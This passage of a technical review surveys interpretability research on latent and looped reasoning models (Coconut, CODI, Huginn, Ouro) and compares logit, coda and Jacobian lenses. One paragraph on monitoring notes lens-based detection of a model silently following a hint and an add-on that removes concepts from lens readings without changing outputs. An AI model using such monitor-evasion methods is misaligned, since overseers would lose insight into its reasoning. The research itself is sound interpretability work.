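- The *base model* had no training on the task.

The last two have no latent positions of their own, so Aswal and colleagues forced them to use some.

The pause-token model lacks only the feedback. It still does hidden computation, because its extra positions pass through every layer, attend to the question and store keys and values in the cache.

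Hao and colleagues had already trained a model like this when they introduced Coconut. It solved 96.6% of the ProsQA puzzles, compared with 97.0% for Coconut, and 24.1% of the GSM8k problems, compared with 34.1%. Feedback seemed to help with arithmetic but not with the logic puzzles that had inspired the search claim.

### The same search without feedback

Aswal and colleagues repeated the search measurement on the GPT-2 models, and the table shows their results. The first number in each cell is the share of puzzles in which the most probable candidate was correct. The second is how evenly probability is spread among the candidates, from 0 (all on one) to 1 (equal shares).

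| Model | After 1 position | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1% / 0.47 | 63.2% / 0.48 | 85.2% / 0.26 | 92.9% / 0.14 |
| Pause-token | 64.9% / 0.51 | 71.6% / 0.48 | 88.6% / 0.23 | 97.3% / 0.13 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 90.7% / 0.46 | 89.1% / 0.32 | 86.6% / 0.37 | 70.9% / 0.38 |
| CODI | 64.4% / 0.33 | 51.0% / 0.32 | 66.7% / 0.22 | 78.6% / 0.19 |
| Written-reasoning | 83.9% / 0.15 | 70.8% / 0.24 | 65.1% / 0.26 | 70.3% / 0.27 |
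| Base | 68.8% / 0.33 | 55.6% / 0.37 | 51.3% / 0.39 | 57.7% / 0.40 |

Coconut's readings start broad and then narrow to the correct candidate, as Hao and colleagues described. The pause-token model's readings do the same, slightly more clearly, and that model also matched Coconut's pattern when Aswal and colleagues used Llama. The mixed-stage Coconut does feed vectors back, but its pattern reverses and the readings get worse with depth. So the pattern depends more on how the model was trained than on whether it feeds vectors back.

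Another problem with the claim is that, according to the appendix, the total probability Coconut gave to all the candidates after one latent step rounds to zero. The early "spread" therefore describes only how the candidates divide a tiny fraction of the probability.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut tends to give its final answer as soon as it sees the closing marker, however few latent steps it has taken. In the last stage of training, the answer always follows the marker, so the model may lose the ability to continue with a written step. The mixed-stage Coconut continues to train on the earlier stages, and its candidates have a total probability of 0.97 after one latent step. The rise in Coconut's readings at later steps might therefore partly reflect which stages it has retained best.

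### Intermediate values without feedback

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last layer and checked whether the decoded tokens included an intermediate value from the written solution. The table gives the percentage of GSM8k problems where the tokens included such a value, again for GPT-2. It numbers the vectors from one, not from zero as Aswal and colleagues do.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | All |
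|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 | 70.1 | 41.5 |
| Coconut | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 45.4 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 44.4 | 44.4 | 52.6 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 30.1 | 46.6 | 42.1 |
| Pause-token | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| Written-reasoning | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| Base | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

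The pause-token model has the highest overall rate, 62.1% compared with 41.5% for CODI. CODI's overall rate is lower because it shows almost nothing at every second vector. At the others, its rate is higher than the pause-token model's. These results suggest that a model can have readable intermediate values without feedback, but not that the values are more readable without it.

The pause-token model's seven readings for a given problem may also be nearly the same. On arithmetic, only 1.9% of the variation among its vectors comes from their position, while 72.6% comes from differences between problems.

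*Scratchpad Thinking* interpreted the alternation between readable and unreadable vectors as storing and computing in turn. The same alternation appears in the written-reasoning model, which never trained with latent steps, so it can't be specific to CODI's distillation. Aswal and colleagues suggest it may come from training on written solutions or from the measurement itself. The strict alternation disappears in CODI on Llama.

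Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the values appear in order, with the first vector matching the first written step, the second vector matching the second step, and so on. For CODI on GPT-2, the match rate was 63.9% at the first vector, 15.3% at the third and 3.2% at the fifth. The rate fell at later vectors in every trained model. They take this as evidence that the vectors don't work as an ordered scratchpad.

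This test is too strict for CODI, though. If a model's results appear at every other vector, the second result is at the third vector and counts as a mismatch. The rates also seem to include all 1,319 test problems, few of which have a fifth or sixth step to match. The decline rules out a scratchpad with one step per vector, but not one with a different layout.

The results for Llama make it harder to connect readable values with good reasoning. The base Llama model solved only 7.7% of the problems, but its overall rate of readable values was 30.7%, about the same as CODI's 30.2%. The mixed-stage Coconut was the most accurate latent model at 51.7%, yet its rate of readable values was only 9.0%. Ordinary Coconut had a rate of 72.5% but solved only 33.2% of the problems.

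### Removing the vectors

Readable values can differ in how much they affect a model's answers, so Aswal and colleagues also tested the models with the latent or pause positions removed. Each cell gives the accuracy with and without those positions.

| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8k, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | GSM8k, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
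| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| Pause-token | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

On the logic puzzles, only the mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2 gets noticeably worse. The supposed search is therefore most visible on a task the models can solve without it.

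Most models need the extra positions to do well on arithmetic. This includes the pause-token model, whose accuracy falls to 3.9% on Llama without them, so accuracy can depend on extra positions even when nothing feeds back through them. Without the extra positions, Coconut gets 7.7% on GPT-2, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a model trained to answer directly. Part of Coconut's drop therefore probably comes from testing it in a situation it never trained for.

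The mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2 does better at arithmetic without latent steps, scoring 39.1% instead of 30.8%, even though its latent vectors often contain a correct intermediate value.

### Restoring them one group at a time

To measure what the vectors do when they are present, Aswal and colleagues ran the patching test described earlier for CODI, which puts vectors from a first run on one problem into a second run on another. They scored each patch by

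$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the first run's answer probabilities and those of the patched or unpatched second run. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the first run's output, and 0 means that it does nothing.

On the logic puzzles, restoring the question's positions recovers about 90% of Coconut's output, as estimated from the average divergences, while restoring any single latent position recovers almost nothing. This is strong evidence that the answer comes from the question.

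On arithmetic, restoring all of Coconut's latent positions recovers about 69%, compared with 52% for the question. For the pause-token model, the figures are 43% and 54%. Aswal and colleagues describe CODI's latent positions as more effective than the question, based on results for individual layers, but the averages in their appendix are higher for the question (60%) than for the latent positions (48%). In all three models, the extra positions hold information that can affect the answer. Feedback seems to make the largest difference in Coconut.

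### Which directions in a vector matter

A latent vector might affect the answer through only a few directions. To look for them, Aswal and colleagues computed gradients, which measure how a small change to the vector would change the model's error. They found the main directions among the gradients from many problems and kept enough to account for 95% of the gradients' total energy (the sum of their squared sizes). On arithmetic, this gave 100 to 155 directions out of 768 for Coconut on GPT-2.

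They then rescaled the part of each latent vector $h$ that lies along these directions:

$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\,B B^{\top} h$$

The columns of $B$ are the chosen directions. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes this part of the vector, and values above 1 amplify it. The control used the same procedure with the same number of random directions.

Removing the chosen directions lowered Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing random ones lowered it only to 34.6%. CODI's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 35.7% when the chosen directions were removed and barely changed when random ones were. This is good evidence that specific parts of the latent vectors matter for arithmetic, but it doesn't show what those parts contain. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet connected these parts to readable concepts.

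On the logic puzzles, removing the chosen directions had no effect on Coconut. Amplifying them tenfold changed only 0.2% of its answers, while amplifying them 100 times changed 34.4%, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the vectors still have a graded influence on the answer and that the model doesn't simply bypass them. But a vector scaled up 100 times is unlike anything the model normally produces, so the larger effect shows that these directions can influence the answer but doesn't show that they usually do.

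### What the controls rule out

The controls show that finding a readable pattern in a latent reasoning model isn't enough to conclude that latent reasoning caused it. If the pattern also appears without feedback or without CODI's distillation, then whichever is missing isn't necessary for the pattern.

These results leave open whether a model uses the values a lens can read. Two models can have the same readable value for different reasons, and both can use it. The pause-token model might search through the puzzle within its 12 layers. Both models would then be searching, and Hao and colleagues would be wrong only about where the search happens.

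The number swaps by Cywinski and colleagues are direct evidence that CODI uses some of its vectors. The controls don't weaken this result, because it comes from changing a vector and predicting the effect. Trying the same swap on a pause-token model would show whether this use depends on feeding the vectors back into the model.

The case that Coconut performs a search is weaker because no such result supports it. The model does not need the latent steps, restoring them barely changes its output, and the same readings appear in a model without feedback.

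### Mixing words in ordinary models

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition in ordinary models, fine-tuned Coconut models and models trained from scratch.

For ordinary models, they used Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. Instead of picking one token at each step, it feeds in a weighted average of token embeddings:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_k p_{t,k}\, e_k$$

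Here $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$ and $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. If the model assigns 60% to "add" and 40% to "multiply", the next input is a blend of the two embeddings, which might let the model pursue both operations.

They tested this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and on a much smaller model. Every 50 steps, they replaced the blend with its most probable token and compared the model's internal vectors with and without this replacement. The vectors were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave nearly the same predictions in both cases. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites a separate analysis, which also found that the most probable token dominates what Soft Thinking predicts next.

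However, the blending weights in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as a mixture of 95.5% one token and 4.5% another. Such an input is bound to resemble the dominant token.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. The model's predictions still became sharply concentrated in the last layers. With random weights, the predictions stayed spread out, and the concentration developed gradually over pretraining. This suggests that learning to predict the next word makes a model strongly favor one option near its output, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers had lost the alternatives.

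### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

The fine-tuned Coconut models started from pretrained models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing their latent vectors lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. The GPT-2 version scored 99.0% with and without them.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the latent vectors themselves. They sorted the categories in each puzzle into the correct next step, wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In the written-reasoning model, the correct next step dominated until the end, when the final answer did. In Coconut on GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the start. They conclude that Coconut works out the answer while reading the question and then copies it through the latent steps.

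Other readings of ProsQA models look more like progress. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that categories further from the start tend to gain probability at later latent steps, with a rank correlation of 0.833. Staged training could produce this correlation with or without feedback, so the result needs the same comparison with a pause-token model. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports that a model's output can settle on one option while its internal vectors still carry information about others. A lens that shows only the final answer may therefore miss these alternatives, although they would have little effect on the answers of a model that does equally well without its latent vectors.

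Models trained from scratch gave very different results. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary, teaching them to predict the first node after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of the puzzles with its latent vectors and 13.8% without them. The lens gave the correct next node the highest probability, but wrong neighbours also received a substantial share. The training target encourages such readings, but the drop in accuracy shows that the model relies on its latent steps.

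The size of the vectors also mattered. Of two models with about 15 million parameters, the one with two layers and vectors 768 numbers long averaged 96.0% with latent steps and 30.9% without them. The other, with 12 layers and vectors 320 numbers long, averaged 72.4% and 70.0%. Extra depth alone doesn't explain the smaller drop, because a 12-layer model with vectors 768 numbers long still fell from 91.2% to 34.1%. A narrow vector may not have room for several candidates at once.

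*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) provides the comparison with pause tokens that latent reasoning models need. It covers five versions of one small transformer, all trained on an extended ProsQA. Two used latent reasoning, one answered directly, one wrote out its steps and one used pause tokens. All five did well on puzzles like those in training, but only the two latent models kept working on puzzles that needed longer chains. The other three had relied on shortcuts in the local structure of each puzzle's network.

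The study also traced how one of the latent models searches. An attention head looks up the links from the categories reached so far, and a feed-forward block adds the newly reached ones to the next latent vector. Several other heads then compare the result with the possible answers. The set of categories reached grows with each latent step, which is close to the search Hao and colleagues proposed for Coconut.

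## Do the lenses work on models that loop their layers?

The lenses work on looped models mainly where training has made the vectors readable by the model's output layers. In Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that learned to loop during pretraining, researchers can read candidate answers after each loop, but they haven't found a clear chain of intermediate values. The smaller Ouro models are easier to read. Patching experiments on other looped models show that intermediate results can pass from one loop to the next.

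### How Huginn works

Huginn is a model with depth recurrence, and each token goes through three parts:

1. Two opening layers encode the text.
2. A block of four layers runs many times. It starts from random numbers, and on every loop it receives its own previous output together with the encoding from the opening layers.
3. Two closing layers, called the coda, prepare the result for the unembedding matrix.

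With 16 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4×16 + 2 = 68 layers, although the model has only eight different ones.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, explain that Huginn's number of loops varies at random during training, with an average of 32, and that the loss covers only the final word prediction. The training text may include worked solutions, but nothing ties a particular loop to a written step. Huginn is therefore a useful test of whether latent vectors are readable only when a model learns from written solutions, as CODI does. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in size, architecture and ability.

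### Two ways to read a loop

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, read Huginn's vectors in two ways. One is the ordinary logit lens. The other, the coda lens, sends a vector $s$ through the two closing layers, $C$, before turning it into scores for words:

$$z_{\text{coda}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(s))\big)$$

After the fourth layer of the block, the coda lens computes an output the same way the model normally does, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped looping there. After the other three layers, neither lens computes an output in a way that the model uses.

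Like a tuned lens, the coda lens transforms the vector before unembedding it, but it needs no training because it uses the model's own closing layers. However, those layers can attend to other positions and do further calculations, so a number in the lens's output may not have been in the vector.

### Lenses that disagree

Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on about 2,000 questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", prompting it with instructions and examples to give only the answer. It solved 19% of them. They then ran it with 16 loops on 100 questions and read the last position of the prompt at every layer.

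The table shows the top five tokens for one question at the last loop.

| Layer in the block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| 2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| 3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same pattern held across the 100 questions. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens at the first three layers were numbers or minus signs, but almost none at the fourth were. With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens at the fourth layer were numbers or minus signs, but almost none at the first two were. Someone who used only one lens or read only one layer could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about what the model represents.

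Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output has to serve both the next loop and the coda. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer a more general explanation. They found that the output of each layer in Huginn's block settles towards its own fixed point, a vector that barely changes from one loop to the next. The model then cycles through four different vectors on every loop, so there is no reason to expect one lens to suit all four.

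Studies disagree about the fourth layer. Wang and Reid found that, on ordinary chat prompts, the logit lens's top token matched the word the model wrote next at 15–25% of positions throughout most of the loops. The probability of that word peaked at the fourth layer, where Lu and colleagues got nonsense. The two studies used very different prompts, but nobody has tested whether this explains the disagreement.

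### Looking for the intermediate result

Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step reasoning by tracking how the tokens for the intermediate and final results ranked across the loops. For 2×3+1, these are 6 and 7. If the model works in steps, 6 should rise in the rankings before 7 does.

The researchers selected 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose two results were different single digits. They used the logit lens at the third layer and the coda lens at the fourth, the layers where each gave the most sensible readings.

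Both tokens rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked higher than the intermediate one. Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a latent chain of thought. They also found that the two tokens swapped ranks around the sixth loop in most examples. They suggest that the model may have been revising its answer based on the intermediate result, but leave this question for later work.

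Their baseline makes the curves hard to interpret. They compared the two results, 6 and 7, with the word "the", but all four examples in the prompt had single-digit answers. A model that had learned only to answer with a digit would raise both numbers far above "the" without calculating anything. Tracking an unrelated digit, such as 4, would show whether the model favours 6 in particular.

A later replication also found candidate answers but no intermediate values. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, which reports on a 30-hour research sprint, found that the coda lens gave readable output but the plain logit lens did not. For the third token of the answer to 732+359, the top candidate changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23. With 32 loops the model correctly answered 1091, but with 16 it would have written the wrong digit. The write-up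 gives individual examples like this one but no success rates.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes more systematically, using each model's own output path after every loop. Huginn's prediction had settled after the first loop for only 33% of the tokens in its answers, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops to reach 90%. In six of the other seven models tested, the prediction had settled after the first loop for 76–89% of tokens.

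So Huginn does keep revising its predictions, but revising a guess is different from working through steps. In the team problem, a model's guess could move from 20 to 22 to 24 without the model ever computing the 8 and 16 of the written solution.

### More loops, hardly more accuracy

If the loops worked like written steps, more of them should help on problems that need several steps. Lu and colleagues tested this on GSM8k, again telling the model to answer directly:

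| Loops | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.11% | 4.47% | 4.78% | 4.93% | 4.70% | 4.93% | 4.62% |

Each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so there is no clear gain after eight loops. When the model could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.87% with 64 loops under stricter scoring and 38.13% under looser scoring.

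An experiment by Wang and Reid may help explain why extra loops add so little. Huginn receives an encoding of the prompt on every loop. Partway through, they replaced it with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they made the switch after 12 of the 16 loops. When they instead removed the encoding halfway through, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one loop.

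On these short prompts, Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing its answer from the question, with a memory of only about two loops. For a long calculation, it would need to keep earlier results for longer or recompute them each time.

### Ouro: readable at the end of each loop

The Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their whole stack of layers four times. Training applies the output layers after every loop and penalises poor word predictions there, so the logit lens is much more reliable at the end of an Ouro loop than in the middle of an ordinary model.

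Wang and Reid found that in Ouro-2.6B, the lens's top token matched the next word at 64–71% of positions at the end of a loop, but at only 1–7% in the middle. Blayney and colleagues found a similar dip in Ouro-1.4B. In each later loop, the early layers move the vectors away from a format that the output layers can decode, and the late layers bring them back.

Wang and Reid read the middle of the loops with the Jacobian lens, fitted separately to the end of each loop. On a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, in the second. On 47+38, it already showed "eighty" at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

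These examples suggest that a model's intermediate concepts can be readable even if it hasn't learned to match its latent steps to written ones. Training a model to predict words after every loop may be enough to make its loops partly readable. Huginn's training applies similar but weaker pressure, because its output layers have to work after different numbers of loops.

Training on single facts can also help. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a small looped transformer that learned single facts and two-step combinations of them. Training on the single facts had taught it to produce the intermediate entities as answers, and the intermediate entity was already available after the first loop. The model still often failed to combine the facts correctly.

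### Do later loops use earlier results?

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that the lenses can work on looped models. The study tested a looped model with a four-layer block on chains of ten linked facts, which the model worked through in six loops. At the start of a loop, the researchers replaced the vector for the entity the model had reached with one for a different entity. One loop later, probes could read the entities that follow from the new one. The final answer changed to match the new entity in 77.3–97.9% of cases at loop 5, but almost never before that. If the replacement had simply inserted a finished answer, the change should have appeared earlier.

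*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) reports related evidence from Ouro. The prompts contain facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then ask what colour is in Bob's box. The two models answered 58% and 65% of these questions correctly after one loop, and 94% and 99.5% after three.

To see what the later loops add, Mu and Wang copied the last position's attention queries from the third loop into the first. This corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that the model got wrong after one loop and right after three. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about as many as guessing among four colours would.

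They then took the queries from a prompt in which Bob has a different box. The model most often gave the colour that box has in the current prompt (45% and 48% of the time) and rarely gave the other prompt's answer. The queries therefore seem to carry something like "look in box C", not the name of a colour. But in the larger model, about a third of the answers followed the position of a line in the prompt. A lens reading of the residual stream doesn't directly show what a query would match, so it could miss this kind of intermediate result.

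The evidence for arithmetic is much weaker. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested Ouro-1.4B on problems of the form $a+b-c$, such as a girl who has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. After the last loop, the vector just before the last digit of the answer contained a faint trace of $a+b$, but this could also have been the finished answer with $c$ added back. Replacing this part of the vector changed the answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether the model uses it.

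### What a failed reading can mean

The simplest explanation for Lu and colleagues' result is that Huginn doesn't solve these problems in steps. It gets most of them wrong, and it might answer the rest with a shortcut or finish both operations within a loop or two. It also fails on GSM8k, so there may be little successful multi-step reasoning to find.

But the steps could exist in coordinates that the lens doesn't use. Even a trained probe can fail when the coordinates change between loops. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes trained on Ouro's first loop worked poorly on later loops. In Huginn, a probe trained on the first loop had no measurable loss of accuracy by the fourth loop, but some by the eighth. Changes between loops may therefore be less of a problem in Huginn than the differences between the four layers within each loop.

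Lu and colleagues may also have missed calculations made earlier in the prompt, because they read only its last position. A model could calculate 2×3 as soon as it has read the 3. Some of the small transformers that Liang and Pan trained to answer directly did their calculations while reading the question.

Finally, the information may be there but too faint to read. Shalev Merin showed this with a digit copied from the question, which is much simpler than an intermediate result. Each set of ten prompts differed only in that digit, so any difference between their later vectors had to come from it. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe that compared the ten vectors identified the digit 92–97% of the time. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, identified it only 15–23% of the time, where chance is 10%. Since a trained probe can miss a digit that is present, a logit lens that shows no 6 is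 weak evidence that the model never computed one.

Changing the vectors can help separate these explanations, but failed interventions can be ambiguous too. When Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another in Ouro-2.6B, the answer changed as expected in 38% of trials if they maintained the swap from the second loop to the fourth, but in 21% if they made it only in the second loop, because later loops often restored the original answer. On two-step questions in Huginn, swapping the intermediate concept worked in only 5 of 90 cases, but the model answered only 25 of the 90 correctly without intervention.

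## Which tools read what the two lenses miss?

The Jacobian lens is the best-tested tool for finding intermediate steps that the logit lens and the tuned lens miss. It interprets a vector by its average effect on the model's immediate and later output. In large language models, it has found unspoken steps that change the answer when researchers replace them. But no published study seems to have applied it to CODI or Coconut, and an attempt to replicate its results on GPT-2 failed. Other tools describe vectors in full sentences, and some training methods try to make latent vectors readable from the start.

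### How the Jacobian lens works

A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the last layer's vector when one number in an earlier vector changes slightly. For each layer $\ell$, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines an average Jacobian:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s,\; u \ge s}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\partial y_u}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}$$

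$h_{\ell,s}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $s$, and $y_u$ is the last layer's vector at position $u$, which is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. To read a vector, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the usual output steps:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

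Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. The logit lens therefore relies on directions keeping their meaning from layer $\ell$ to the last layer.

In the toy model from the second section, whose vocabulary is 8, 16 and 24, the logit lens reads the vector $(1, 0.2)$ as 8. Suppose the later layers swap the two coordinates on average. Then $J_\ell h = (0.2, 1)$ and the scores for the three tokens are 0.4, 2.0 and 1.8, so the Jacobian lens reads 16.

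Averaging over prompts separates the model's general tendency to output a word from its use of that word in one context. In the team problem, changing the vector that holds 8 also affects the score for 24, because the model uses the 8 to compute 24. Over many unrelated prompts, such effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the tendency to output "8".

Later positions matter because a model often stores information before using it. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" when it reads "Michael Jordan", although the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". Nanda points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single position only slightly outperform the logit lens in the paper's tests, so most of the measured advantage comes from later positions. This could make the lens well suited to CODI and Coconut,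 whose latent vectors affect the text only at later positions.

The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show results the model has not yet computed at that layer. Nanda explains that a fitted map picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including what later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger much of this later processing.

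### Swapping an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude models use the concepts the lens finds. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider concept with ant, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The swap uses a direction for each token, given by that token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. With the directions for spider and ant as the columns of $V$, the new vector is

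$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h.$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, the two numbers in $c$ measure how strongly $h$ contains each direction, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If $c$ is 5 for spider and 1 for ant, the swap makes it 1 for spider and 5 for ant. The part of $h$ unrelated to either direction stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

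Swapping the intermediate concept, spider for ant, took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, 8 for 6. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for spider already contains some of the answer. If it did, swapping spider for ant would indirectly swap 8 for 6, and both swaps should work at the same depth. The evidence was less clear when Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept.

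In another test, Gurnee and colleagues estimated each intermediate concept's vector without the lens. They averaged internal vectors over prompts that imply the concept, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a part that a few lens directions can express, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part produced the expected answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also kept the concept's lens directions at their original values, swapping the remainder succeeded in only 6%. So in these models, the small part that the lens can read has most of the effect on the answer.

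The lens can also show the steps of a longer calculation. Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers. In separate patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the calculation.

In a test on countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, but they worked poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the directions the lens can read, or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. Either would be a problem for CODI, whose readable vectors mostly hold small numbers.

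### Readable concepts that the model doesn't use

A concept can be readable at a position where swapping it rarely changes the answer. In *MicroLens* (2026), a model needs the intermediate concept Texas to answer questions that mention Dallas. "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there changes the answer in 92–98% of cases. It is just as readable at the last token, but swapping it there almost never changes the answer once the model has passed the information on.

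Whether a readable representation affects the output also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and asked it either to continue the text or to answer questions about its language. For Spanish passages, "Spanish" was about equally readable under both tasks. Replacing the "Spanish" representation with "French" changed the language the model named and the famous author it chose, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

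An intervention can change the lens reading with almost no effect on the answer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) replaced the output of one attention block with its output on a passage in another language. The lens reading moved clearly towards the new language, but the model chose the answer that fits that language in only 1 of 80 cases. Replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer produced that answer in 29 cases.

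For monitoring, the lens is therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for proving what a model is doing. In a comment on Nanda's review, one user reports using it to detect when a model silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies, but the improvement was smaller than the user had required in advance. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that removed concepts from the lens's readings without changing the model's outputs.

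### What the Jacobian lens misses

Like the other lenses, the Jacobian lens has one direction per token. Nanda expects that even a model that splits numbers into digits has a single direction for 22, but the lens can't label that direction because 22 is not a single token in such a model. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the readings to longer phrases by comparing the phrases' directions with those of single tokens.

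The readings also leave out how concepts relate to each other. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether three models use lens directions to assign concepts to roles, and found no causal evidence that they do. But pushing vectors along the same directions affected two of the models' outputs about the roles.

At a typical position in the middle layers, only about 25 lens directions are active above chance, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream. Much of the remaining variation seems to concern grammar and other routine processing, so the lens isn't necessarily missing 90% of the reasoning. But the remainder could still contain a lot of information that the lens can't show.

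The averaging also affects what the lens finds. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way as they pass through the model. A value that affects the output differently in every problem might therefore average out. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that correct intermediate concepts are easier to find when the reading is separated into predictions about the next few words and predictions about concepts that may come up later.

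In roughly the first third of the layers, readings are mostly noise. *R-lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by changing how gradients pass backwards through the model, so that fewer errors build up. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. The advantage generally grew with model size, but there was none in the smallest models tested.

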